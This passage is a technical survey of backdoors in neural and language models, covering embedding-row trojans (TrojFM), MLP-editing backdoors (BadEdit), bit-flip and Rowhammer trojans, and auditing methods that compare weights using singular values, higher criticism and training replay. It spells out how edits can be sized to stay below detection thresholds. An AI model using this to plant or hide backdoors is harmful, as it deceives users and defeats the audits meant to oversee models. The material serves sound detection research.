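Each token has its own row in the input embedding matrix, so an attacker can attach a behaviour to one word by changing that row. *TrojFM* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned only the embedding of a trigger word, such as "literally" or "invariably". Training pushed the model's internal state at the end of each text containing the trigger toward the same point. The altered model tends to give the same answer to every text with the trigger, but the attacker doesn't choose that answer.

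Nie and colleagues report that the attack changed 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ % of the weights in Llama-3-8B. This seems too low, since a single embedding row in that model has 4,096 entries, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵ % of its eight billion weights. Their figure for Llama-2-70B, 2.37 × 10⁻⁵ %, matches two embedding rows. By any of these figures, more than 99.9999% of the weights stayed the same.

On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 93.5% for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 98.3% for sorting news by topic. The rate is the share of triggered texts that the model put in the class it chose most often. With only two sentiment classes, even an untouched model would score at least 50%.

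If a model has a separate output matrix, changing a token's embedding row has no effect on text without that token, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the change. Accuracy on untriggered reviews was 93.0% before the attack and 92.4% after it. Later fine-tuning of Llama-2-70B on clean data only reduced the trojan's success rate on reviews from 91.5% to 90.9%, probably because the clean data seldom contained the trigger, so training hardly changed its row.

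When an auditor subtracts the pre-edit copy, the difference is zero everywhere except in the changed rows. A matrix with one non-zero row has rank one, so the difference for a one-row trojan is sparse and rank-one. The embedding matrix has a layer share of 100%.

### The embedding-shift test

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, had already published a test that looks for trigger words in this matrix. It uses the pre-trained model as the reference, along with a table of word frequencies in ordinary text. If δ is the difference between a word's row in the suspect and in the pre-trained model, and f is the word's frequency, the score is

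‖δ‖ / log(max(f, 20))

Common words receive more updates during fine-tuning, so their rows move further. Zhang and colleagues argue that the movement grows roughly with the logarithm of a word's frequency, and the division corrects for this. A trigger is usually rare in ordinary text but frequent in the poisoned data, so its row moves much further than its frequency predicts. The floor of 20 keeps very rare words from scoring high just because the divisor is close to zero.

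In one BERT model fine-tuned on poisoned film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. The remedy was to reset the rows of the 200 highest-scoring words to their pre-trained values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reset on seven backdoors that still worked on every triggered review after pruning and a little clean fine-tuning. Adding the reset left the success rate at 100% for the four backdoors made by ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, but cut it to about 11% on average for the three that manipulated the trigger's embedding directly. Resetting the trigger's row is therefore not always enough, because ordinary fine-tuning can also store the backdoor elsewhere.

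Their main defence replaces a random selection of the suspect model's weights with pre-trained ones, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. One variant instead keeps the weights that changed most and replaces the rest. Without the row reset, a backdoor confined to the trigger's embedding still succeeded 100% of the time against this variant, presumably because the most-changed weights included the trojan. With the reset, it succeeded 14% of the time.

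A later method, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), looks for poisoned weights individually throughout the model. It reduced average attack success to 23.6%, compared with 36.5% for Fine-mixing. When it selected weights only by the square of their change, average attack success was 38.1%. The size of a weight's change is therefore a poor indicator of poisoning when fine-tuning has changed all the weights.

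If the trainer froze the embeddings, as Khilar did, δ and the score are zero for every word. The scores are also zero if someone changes only an MLP matrix of a finished model. A zero result therefore shows only that the embeddings are unchanged, and the model could still contain a trojan. The test also can't use an independent reproduction with a different seed as its reference, because every row would differ by an amount comparable to its length.

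### A few MLP matrices

*BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) installs backdoors by adapting methods for editing facts. It changes one MLP matrix in each of three neighbouring layers (15 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and 5 to 7 in GPT-J). These matrices hold 31 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights, or about 2%, and 200 million of GPT-J's 6 billion, or about 3%. Nearly every entry in them can change, so the difference is sparse only across the model as a whole.

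A ROME edit can use one key because a subject's name produces similar hidden activity in different sentences. Li and colleagues found that the activity at a trigger word varies too much with the surrounding text for one key to be enough, so they took one key from each of 15 poisoned examples and another from each clean version. The update has the same form as MEMIT's, so its rank in each matrix is at most 30, the number of keys, compared with a possible maximum of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Its stable rank is probably well below 30 because half of the keys come from the same trigger word.

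BadEdit also divides the required change among the layers as MEMIT does, so each of the three matrices should have a layer share of roughly a third. An auditor with the pre-edit copy would easily see three low-rank changes in neighbouring layers, which would show that someone had used an editing method. But a MEMIT batch of 30 harmless corrections could look the same, so the auditor would still have to find out what the edit does.

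The backdoors worked on every triggered film review in both models, and GPT-2 XL's accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 57.8%. After further fine-tuning on the full clean training set, they still worked on 100% of triggered reviews in GPT-2 XL and 89% in GPT-J. An auditor may therefore receive a model that still contains such a trojan after a later, honest update has changed the other weights too.

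Li and colleagues also tried editing different layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Attacks were much weaker in the first ten layers and the last five, but success was close to 100% from layer 15 to layer 35. This is possibly because the model is still building its representation of the trigger in the early layers, while an edit in the last layers leaves too little of the network to carry its effect to the answer. An attacker has about twenty layers to choose from, so the auditor can't check only the layers that BadEdit uses by default.

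Fine-tuned backdoors can leave their traces elsewhere. Khilar read triggers in the early layers, where BadEdit's attacks were weak.

### Single bits

Flipping a single stored bit can change a weight substantially. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) put a trojan into ResNet-18, an image classifier, by flipping 84 of its 88 million weight bits. The network then assigned 92% of test images to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger pattern was present. Each weight was an 8-bit number, so the attack changed at most 84 of 11 million weights, all in the last layer.

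By 2025, flipping a single bit was enough to plant a trojan in a classifier. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reported an average success rate of 99.6% on image classifiers with 32-bit weights, with an average accuracy loss of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reported 98.9% on classifiers with quantized weights, which use fewer bits, with no average loss of accuracy. *FlipVLA* (2026) extended bit-flip backdoors to models that control robots from images and instructions. It used a limited number of flips rather than one, and its success rates ranged from 90.22% to 100%.

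*SBFA* (2025) showed that flipping one bit can reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero, and that bits with this effect occur in many layers and types of weight. Such a flip damages the model rather than planting a backdoor, and a user would notice the damage at once.

The number format determines how far a bit flip moves a weight. In the 8-bit format that Rakin and colleagues used, the step between neighbouring values is 1/127 of the layer's largest weight. Flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step, and flipping the highest moves it by 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight. The new value is still within the format's range, so a check for out-of-range values would not reveal the change.

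A 32-bit floating-point weight has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two. A weight of 0.01 can become 0.02, 0.04 or 0.16, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into a number with 37 digits. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that mantissa flips are too small for their purpose and that flipping the top exponent bit makes the model malfunction. A working trojan of this kind therefore changes one weight by an unusually large amount, but by far less than flipping the top exponent bit would.

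The released file may not contain the change. These attacks typically use Rowhammer, which disturbs bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. *ROBBIN* (2026) stresses that such attacks alter the model while it is running and leave no forensic evidence. The file on disk stays clean, so an auditor would have to compare the weights in memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026) chooses from the bits that a particular memory module can flip, so the affected weights can differ between machines. If someone instead wrote the same change into a file before publishing it, an ordinary file comparison would reveal it.

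### Exact zeros with and without a pre-edit copy

An auditor who has a pre-edit copy in the same number format needs no detection threshold. Every weight the attacker left alone is bit-identical, so even one non-zero entry in the difference between the copies stands out. The total size of the difference would be far less informative. If eight billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, their norm is about 1,800. Changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.16 produces a difference of 0.15, or 0.008% of that norm.

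Comparing every weight in two large models can be slow. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) note in *BitFlipScope* that storage and network speed often limit the comparison more than arithmetic does. They first run both models to find the layer where their internal activity diverges, then compare hashes (short fingerprints of the data) of a few matrices in that layer. With a clean reference, their method can trace a fault to the exact weight and bit. But if an embedding row has been altered, the activity diverges only when the test text contains the trigger, so an auditor looking for trojans would do better to hash every matrix.

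Without a clean reference, Karamat and colleagues can narrow the fault down only to a layer. They scale each layer's contribution by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and add up the resulting changes in the loss. A damaged layer gives an unusually large total. A trojan that barely changes the loss on ordinary text may be hard to detect with this test.

Nearly every weight differs between a model and an independent reproduction of it, even without a trojan. If about one bf16 weight in 1,000 matches by chance, a row of 4,096 weight differences would contain around four exact zeros, whether or not someone had planted a trojan in that row. The auditor can't find the trojan by counting changed weights and has to look for unusually large differences or unusually strong directions.

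Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model gives a difference of zero wherever rounding or frozen layers left a weight unchanged. These zeros don't identify a trojan if fine-tuning also changed the weights that the trojan modifies.

### Sparse and rank-one changes of equal size

The table compares four possible changes to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Each change has a Frobenius norm of 1, and its non-zero entries all have the same magnitude.

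| Change | Exact zeros | Largest entry | Largest singular value | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 99.9999% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 entries in one row | 99.99% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 entries, no two in the same row or column | 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Every entry, in a rank-one pattern | 0% | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

A bit flip resembles the single-entry change, a TrojFM trojan resembles the single-row change, and a ROME edit resembles the rank-one change. If a pre-edit copy is available to subtract, the fraction of zeros in the weight difference distinguishes the ROME-like change from the others, and the stable rank of the difference distinguishes scattered entries from a single row.

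Structureless noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry has a norm of about 10, and adding any of the four changes raises the total only to about 10.05. The largest of the million noise entries would typically be about 0.05, and the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.63 by the Bai–Yin law.

The scattered entries, at 0.1, are larger than any expected noise entry, but their singular values can't be distinguished from those of the noise. The rank-one pattern has entries a tenth the size of typical noise and a singular value well above 0.63. Either entry size or singular values would reveal the single entry or the altered row. If the attacker spread the same norm over 10,000 scattered entries of 0.01 each, neither measure would reveal the change, although 99% of the entries in the difference from a pre-edit copy would still be exactly zero.

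Rank-one changes are harder to find in the differences between real trained models because those differences have strong directions of their own. If the stable rank were about a quarter of the value for structureless noise, as in Altaf's mismatched OLMo pair, the largest singular value would be about twice as large at the same total norm. In this example, it would rise from 0.63 to about 1.3, exceeding the rank-one change's singular value of 1.

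## When structure shows an edit that size hides

An auditor who has only an independent reproduction sees the sum of the edit E and the noise N. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) pointed out that rounding differences between machines or software frameworks could conceal a small malicious change to the weights. How large a change they can conceal depends on which property of the difference the auditor measures. The calculation is simplest if the noise is unstructured, meaning the entries of N are independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. Real training differences break that assumption, so the resulting thresholds are optimistic.

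### Why the total hardly moves

Squaring the norm of D = N + E gives

‖D‖² = ‖N‖² + ‖E‖² + 2⟨N, E⟩

where ⟨N, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the edit is independent of the noise, positive and negative products mostly cancel, and squared norms simply add. Writing e for ‖E‖ / ‖N‖,

‖D‖ ≈ ‖N‖ √(1 + e²) ≈ ‖N‖ (1 + e²/2)

so an edit with 1% of the noise's norm raises the total by only 0.005%.

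A 2,048 × 8,192 matrix, a common size for the down-projection of a one-billion-parameter model, has 2²⁴ entries, or about 16.8 million. Noise with standard deviation σ per entry therefore has a norm close to σ√(mn) = 4,096σ. That norm has a standard deviation of only 0.7σ across random draws, so an auditor who knew σ exactly could notice an increase of 3.5σ, or five standard deviations. An edit would need a norm of about 170σ, or 4.2% of the noise norm, to produce that increase.

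But that edit raises the total by less than 0.1%, and nobody knows σ that precisely for a real training run. The same-seed distances that Chang and colleagues measured vary enough to hide an edit whose norm is 17% of the noise's.

### When a rank-one edit separates from the noise

The largest singular value of unstructured noise is σ(√m + √n), the Bai–Yin value, which is 135.8σ for this matrix. A rank-one edit has only one nonzero singular value, which equals its norm. The edit starts to show when its norm reaches 64σ, because adding the noise raises that singular value above 135.8σ.

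The singular value that the edit produces in D includes a contribution from the noise. The edit can be written as E = θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and θ is the edit's norm. Multiplying D by uᵀ from the left gives θvᵀ plus a random row vector of length about σ√n. These two parts are nearly at right angles, so their combined length is about √(θ² + σ²n), which is more than θ. Multiplying D by v from the right has a similar effect.

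Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the sharp threshold behind this effect. They studied data with many variables in which a few directions have extra variance. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the others only if the extra variance exceeds a critical value. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same critical value for real data.

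Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a version that fits the auditor's problem directly, with a low-rank matrix added to a large rectangular matrix of noise. Rescaled to noise with standard deviation σ, their condition for a rank-one edit is

θ > σ(mn)^(1/4)

Above this threshold, the largest singular value of D approaches

√((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ

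Below the threshold θ = σ(mn)^(1/4), the largest singular value stays at σ(√m + √n), and its singular vectors do not align with u or v. At the threshold, this value equals the one given by the formula for larger θ, so the edit's singular value rises gradually from the edge of the noise as θ increases.

For the 2,048 × 8,192 matrix, (mn)^(1/4) is 64. The threshold is therefore 64σ, or 1/64 (1.56%) of the noise norm. An edit of that size raises the total norm by about 0.012%. The table shows what happens as the edit grows.

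| Edit norm | Share of noise norm | Largest singular value of D | Cosine with the edit's u | Cosine with the edit's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64σ or less | up to 1.56% | 135.8σ | 0 | 0 |
| 80σ | 1.95% | 138.8σ | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 128σ | 3.1% | 166.3σ | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 256σ | 6.3% | 275.7σ | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These values are limits for very large matrices, but they are already close at this size. The largest singular value of pure noise varies by only about 0.2σ here, so the 3σ gap in the second row would stand out. The auditor can use the last two columns to learn what the edit does. At 128σ, the top singular vectors already point mostly along the edit's directions.

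The threshold is a fraction 1/(mn)^(1/4) of the noise norm, and this fraction shrinks as the matrix grows. Doubling both dimensions divides it by about 1.4.

For a given norm, a change of higher rank is harder to detect from its singular values. If a change has eight equal singular values, each is 1/√8 of its norm, so the norm has to reach 181σ, or 4.4% of the noise norm, before any of them separates from the noise. An ideal test of total size does at least as well, but it requires more precise knowledge of σ.

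Spreading an edit over several layers also helps hide it. If MEMIT divides an edit of norm a among six matrices of this size, each update has norm a/6, so a must exceed 384σ for the update to be detectable in any one matrix. But the six updates should share nearly the same output direction. If the auditor places the six difference matrices side by side, they form one 2,048 × 49,152 matrix containing a rank-one edit of norm a/√6. The detection threshold for this combined matrix is about 100σ, so a needs to exceed only 245σ.

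### Testing a suspected subject

An auditor who suspects a particular false fact can test one direction instead of searching them all. For a ROME edit, the input direction v is C⁻¹k\* scaled to length 1, where k\* is the subject's key. The auditor can compute both k\* and C by running the suspect model, because the keys are computed before the edited matrix is applied. The reproduction's keys wouldn't work, since its hidden units can have a different order and meaning.

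The test multiplies the difference by v:

Dv = θu + Nv

With unstructured noise, Nv has 2,048 independent entries of standard deviation σ. Its squared length averages 2,048σ², with a standard deviation of 64σ². The edit adds θ² to the average, so raising it by five standard deviations requires θ² = 320σ², or θ = 17.9σ. That is 0.44% of the noise norm, less than a third of the threshold for an unknown direction. Testing 10,000 candidate names at this threshold would produce a false alarm in about 1% of audits of one such matrix.

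If the auditor also knows the output direction u, the test can use a single number, uᵀDv, which equals θ plus noise of standard deviation σ. An edit then reaches five standard deviations when θ is 5σ, or 0.12% of the noise norm. But u depends on the planted answer, and ROME finds u by optimization. Repeating the optimization on the suspect model may not recover u, because the model already gives the planted answer and there is little left to change.

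When there was no noise, Sun and colleagues' attack used the input direction to recover between 94% and 99% of the subjects in batches of 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. For MEMIT, the attack stopped improving once they estimated C from 100 samples of text, instead of their usual 100,000.

Their first step, multiplying the difference by C, would be a mistake when there is noise. It turns C⁻¹k\* back into k\*, but it also magnifies the noise in the common directions. In the earlier two-direction example, where C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal, it makes the edit about ten times as long and the noise along k\* about a hundred times as large. The auditor does better to multiply D by C⁻¹k\* and ignore the rest of the matrix.

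### Comparing the thresholds with real edits

The noise from a full same-seed rerun has a norm about 1.34 times that of the weights. If that ratio also holds for the edited matrix, the three thresholds become 2.1% of the weight norm when neither direction is known, 0.59% when the input direction is known, and 0.16% when both are known.

Published edit norms suggest that some single edits would exceed the first of these thresholds. Holmov and colleagues reported an average norm of 3.91 for ROME edits to LLaMA-3.2 3B, or about 0.0008 per entry. If the matrix's own entries are typically about 0.02, the edit's norm is 3.9% of the matrix's norm, above the 1.9% threshold for a matrix of that size (3,072 × 8,192). In GPT-2 XL, the average edit had a norm of 18.47 and would exceed the 2.4% threshold unless the typical weight were larger than 0.24. These comparisons assume that the published figures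 are Frobenius norms and that reruns of those models would differ as much as the one-billion-parameter reruns did.

Backdoors from fine-tuning can be much smaller. In Khilar's models, the whole fine-tuning update was about 0.1% of the weight norm. In the 2,048 × 8,192 matrix, a change of that relative size would fall below all three thresholds even if it were rank one, so an independent reproduction is practically useless for finding it.

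### Sparse edits and layer shares

A change to a single weight is detectable only if it is larger than the largest noise entries. Among 2²⁴ independent Gaussian entries, the largest is about σ√(2 ln 2²⁴) = 5.8σ, which is 0.14% of the noise norm and 0.19% of the weight norm. With typical weights of 0.02, the change must be at least about 0.155. A bit flip that turns 0.01 into 0.16 would be borderline.

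If an attacker makes smaller changes to many entries, none of them may look unusual. Donoho and Jin (2004) analyse a test for this situation in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who described a psychologist who was pleased to find 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed asking whether the number of significant results is itself surprising.

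Higher criticism asks that question at every significance level α up to some limit and keeps the largest answer:

HC = max over α of (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − α))

where "observed" and "expected" are counts of entries that are significant at level α.

Suppose that an attacker shifts 1,000 entries of the 2,048 × 8,192 matrix by 2.9σ each. The edit's norm is only 92σ, or 2.2% of the noise norm. Noise alone produces about 114 entries beyond 4.5σ in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 11. The edit adds about 55, an excess of five standard deviations. The largest entry is a less reliable sign, because on average only one or two altered entries would lie beyond 5.9σ. Counting beyond 4.5σ works because an altered entry is much more likely than an unaltered one to lie that far out. Donoho and Jin show that the best place to look is often well beyond the size of the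 shift.

They also derive the limit of what any test can do. Let M be the number of entries, M^(1−β) the number of altered ones, and σ√(2r ln M) the size of each shift. As M grows, detection becomes possible only if r exceeds

β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4

(1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without knowing β or r. A test based on the largest entry does equally well only when β is at least 3/4, which in this matrix means 64 altered entries or fewer. For 1,000 altered entries, the boundary corresponds to a shift of 1.7σ. The gap between this and the example's 2.9σ shows that even 16.8 million entries are too few for the limit to be a good guide.

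Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend these results well beyond Gaussian noise. The auditor still needs to know the noise distribution to calculate the expected count. This is a serious problem for training differences, because a few rows may vary much more than the rest and produce large entries without tampering. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) explores methods that avoid this requirement. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests that assume only symmetric noise.

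It is reasonable to assume that the weight differences between two honest runs of the same recipe are symmetric around zero, because swapping the runs flips the sign of every difference. An edit would break this symmetry if it pushed most of its weights in the same direction, but not if its signs were mixed. The argument fails if the reference is a base model, because a fine-tuned model and its parent aren't interchangeable.

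An edit to one embedding row is sparse, and it is easy to look for because each row belongs to a known token. In a row of 4,096 entries, the noise has a norm of about 64σ, and detecting the edit at five standard deviations requires a change of about 21σ. The attacker would therefore have to change the row by about a third of its noise norm, or about 45% of the row's own length, before the edit stood out from a full reproduction.

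Layer share is the least sensitive of the structural measures for a single edit. An edit at the rank-one threshold increases its matrix's squared norm by only 0.024%, which would raise a 1% share of the total to about 1.0002%. Even with unstructured noise, the edit's norm must be 4.2% of the matrix's noise norm to change the share by five standard deviations. If honest shares varied by 1% of their value between reruns, it would have to be 22%. Unlike total size, layer share is unaffected by any factor common to the whole network, such as one pair of runs ending slightly further apart than another. It is most useful for detecting long sequences of edits.

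### Strong directions that training produces on its own

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained weight matrices follow the predictions of random-matrix theory, and that only the largest deviate. This is a problem for the auditor because the rank-one test uses the largest singular values.

Deviations from the random prediction appear early in training. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) reports an almost exact match at initialization, with no singular values beyond the random edge, but by batch 200 more singular values lay near that edge than predicted. The deviations also depend on the matrix. In the Pythia models examined by *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), the value matrices had substantial outliers late in training, while the attention output matrices stayed closer to the random prediction.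 *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats a trained matrix as a signal plus independent noise, but notes that the random distribution fits only in some cases. All of this work concerns single weight matrices, whereas the difference between two nearly unrelated runs should contain the strong directions of both.

One natural outlier is enough to raise the threshold considerably. In Altaf's mismatched OLMo pair, the average stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum. For a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix, that would be about 158, so the largest singular value of the honest noise would be 4,096σ / √158, or about 326σ, which is 2.4 times the random edge. By the formula for the edit's singular value, an edit in an unrelated direction would have to reach about 310σ to produce a larger one. The threshold would rise from 1.56% to 7.6% of the noise norm, or from 2.1% to about 10%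 of the weight norm, and the estimated 3.9% for LLaMA-3.2 would no longer be enough.

The same reasoning gives different results for two models that Youssef and colleagues studied. A single edit to GPT-2 XL appeared to be stronger than every component of the original matrix, so it would probably still be the strongest direction in the difference from a reproduction. An edit to Llama-3 was weaker than the original matrix's strongest component, so it would probably be hidden.

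An auditor who knew that honest differences always contain exactly one outlier could ignore it and examine the second singular value, which would bring the threshold back to about 64σ. This stops working if the number of outliers varies. If honest pairs have between ten and fourteen, an eleventh outlier in the suspect's difference is not evidence of an edit.

The bulk of the singular values may also differ from the random prediction. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's result covers this case, because the threshold depends on the whole distribution of the noise's singular values. Suppose that an honest difference with m rows and a larger number n of columns has singular values s₁ to s_m. Adding an edit of norm θ produces a new singular value z that approximately solves

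[(1/m) Σ z/(z² − sᵢ²)] × [(1/n) (Σ z/(z² − sᵢ²) + (n − m)/z)] = 1/θ²

An auditor can therefore measure the singular values of an honest pair and calculate how large an edit must be to produce a singular value outside the bulk.

The theorem assumes that the edit's directions are random and independent of the noise, but the directions of real edits aren't. ROME avoids common input directions, while the natural outliers of a trained matrix probably lie along them. Removing the most common input directions from D and searching what remains could therefore help the auditor. Nobody seems to have tested this on a pair of reruns.

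Subtracting a nearly unrelated reproduction can add noise. The difference has 1.34 times the norm of the weights, so the auditor would face less noise by examining the suspect matrix alone. For two matrices of equal norm, subtraction reduces the noise only if their cosine exceeds 0.5, and the same-seed rerun's cosine was 0.110. Subtracting 11% of the reproduction, the best fraction, would still leave 99.4% of the original norm. Without subtraction, the ideal rank-one threshold falls from 2.1% to 1.56% of the weight norm, and the reproduction's own outliers don't affect the result.

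The reproduction is still useful as a control because it shows how many outliers an honest run has in each matrix and how strong they are. It is also a useful control for known directions, because noise can be stronger along some subjects' keys than others. The auditor should compare a suspected subject's score with its scores in honest runs, just as Khilar standardizes token scores on clean fine-tunes.

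The number of honest runs needed depends on the false alarm rate the auditor accepts. If the auditor reduces each run to one number, such as its most unusual singular value across all matrices, an honest suspect has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 honest runs of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for each one-billion-parameter rerun, so 19 would take about 14,000. Few auditors could rerun a large model that many times.

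### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study seems to have planted an edit in a language model and then searched for it by comparing the weights with an independent reproduction. The closest experiment is in face recognition. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored copies of FaceNet. Each backdoor let one particular person pass as another when a trigger appeared in the image.

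They took the 512 × 1,792 weight matrix of the last linear layer from 18 of the clean networks and treated each column as a separate vector. After reducing the vectors' dimensions, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to describe where clean vectors normally lie. A network counted as suspicious if its vectors were improbable under this model. They repeated the procedure with rows. Both versions perfectly separated the 12 remaining clean networks from the backdoored ones (AUC 1.0).

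This is encouraging because the method needs no examples of backdoored models. But all 52 networks started from the same pretrained weights, and training changed only the last linear layer and a normalization layer. The best mixture for the columns had 1,792 components, the same as the number of columns in one network. Unnervik and Marcel take this as a sign that separate runs converged to similar weights. Full pretraining runs do not converge this way, even from the same seed. The backdoors also came from poisoned fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a direct edit to a finished matrix.

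Training also gave extra weight to the two people involved in each backdoor. If the clean networks had no comparable weighting, the detector may have responded partly to the extra weighting.

Other methods avoid subtraction by training classifiers to recognize poisoned models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes classifiers trained on simple statistics such as the norm and rank of each weight matrix. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these statistics, so they are suitable for comparing separately trained networks. However, the classifiers need labelled examples of both clean and poisoned models.

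Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted sparse backdoors in a study of 18 checkpoints ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. To detect backdoors, Tanveer compares weights, searches for triggers, and checks the model's activity and output. Tanveer claims only that this method helps decide which models to examine more closely, not that it can show a model has no backdoor.

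*PoTS* (2025) compares weights with a reproduction of only a single training step. The verifier starts from the developer's own weights, repeats the step for selected layers and measures the L2 distance. An honest reproduction then differs by no more than hardware precision allows, so size is a sensitive test. This comparison doesn't show whether structure would reveal an edit after two complete runs have diverged.

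The DataDecide models would be enough for a first experiment. A researcher could plant ROME edits of increasing norm in one run, use the other runs on the same dataset as controls, and record the smallest norm at which each test detects the edit. Repeating the search on untouched runs would give the false alarm rate.

### Which measure suits which edit

The table compares the measures when the only reference is a full independent reproduction. Unless otherwise noted in a row, percentages are relative to the weight norm of the 2,048 × 8,192 example matrix. The noise is 1.34 times that norm.

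| Edit | Total size | Singular values | Individual entries | Layer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit | Hidden | Visible above 2.1% in unstructured noise, or about 10% with one strong natural outlier | Hidden, because nearly every entry changes slightly | Hidden unless the edit is unusually large |
| Small MEMIT batch over six layers | Hidden | Weaker in each matrix, but the six can be examined together | Hidden | Hidden unless the batch is large |
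| Thousands of MEMIT edits in sequence | Visible | Uncertain, because the change can fill all dimensions | Uncertain | Visible, because only the edited matrices grow |
| BadEdit backdoor in three matrices | Probably hidden | Visible if a leading component exceeds the threshold | Hidden | Probably hidden |
| Backdoor from full fine-tuning | Hidden | Hidden at the sizes in Khilar's experiments | Hidden | Hidden |
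| Rank-8 LoRA backdoor | Hidden | Visible above 5.9% if the eight components are equal | Hidden | Hidden if all layers change |
| One embedding row | Hidden | A test of each row is better, and needs a change of about 45% of the row's length | Visible only if some entries change greatly | Hidden |
| 1,000 scattered weights | Hidden | Usually hidden | Visible above about 3.0% with higher criticism, if the noise distribution is known | Hidden |
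| One weight | Hidden | Hidden unless the change is enormous | Visible above 0.19% in Gaussian noise | Hidden |

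## Choosing a reference that shrinks the noise

An auditor can't control the edit but often has some choice of reference. A full rerun is a poor choice because the noise it leaves is larger than the weights. For a matrix of a given size, the smallest visible rank-one edit is a fixed fraction of the noise norm (1/64 in the 2,048 × 8,192 example). With a reference that leaves a hundredth of the noise, the auditor could therefore see an edit a hundred times smaller.

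### Replaying a short stretch of training

An auditor can limit the drift between two runs by loading a checkpoint the developer saved during training, repeating the steps up to the next checkpoint, and comparing the result with the developer's. Each replay starts from the developer's weights, so errors from earlier segments don't carry over.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this procedure as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. They tested it on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, and measured error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained with different initial weights and data order. Replaying single steps gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating the whole run with the same initial weights and data order gave 95.5%, close to the 94.4% that Chang and colleagues later found for a language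 model. Deterministic operations cut the full-run error to 56.9% but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and they did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50.

The verifier accepts a stretch of training if the replayed weights are within a tolerance δ of the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues require

reproduction error < δ < distance between independent models

which for single steps of ResNet-20 allows any value between 0.1% and 100% of the upper limit. They suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. An edit smaller than δ can pass, so the choice matters a great deal.

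Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later exploited this tolerance in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, fabricating training records that passed verification with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They argue that nobody can yet choose an optimal δ, because there is no precise model of how noise affects training. The original scheme also saved time by checking only the largest updates, which lets an attacker influence which steps the verifier checks. One improvement they suggest is to model the direction of training steps as well as their size. An auditor does something similar by examining the singular values of a replay difference and not just its norm.

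For a language model trained without deterministic settings, the closest measurement is the distance of about 2% that Chang and colleagues found after 100 steps. Those runs began at initialization, when training is most sensitive to small disturbances, so a replay from a late checkpoint would probably diverge less. A 100-step replay would take about one GPU-hour at the speed of their full reruns.

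### Making the replay exact

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* removes the noise even when the trainer and auditor use different GPUs. Both compute in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after each layer. This normally erases any difference between their results, but it fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each result near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

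The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. An auditor can't use the method without a rounding log, which took up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2.

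Exact replay also makes it easy to find the first step where two parties' weights differ. They compare hashes of their weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With a hash for every step, 17 comparisons would be enough for a run of 69,369 steps.

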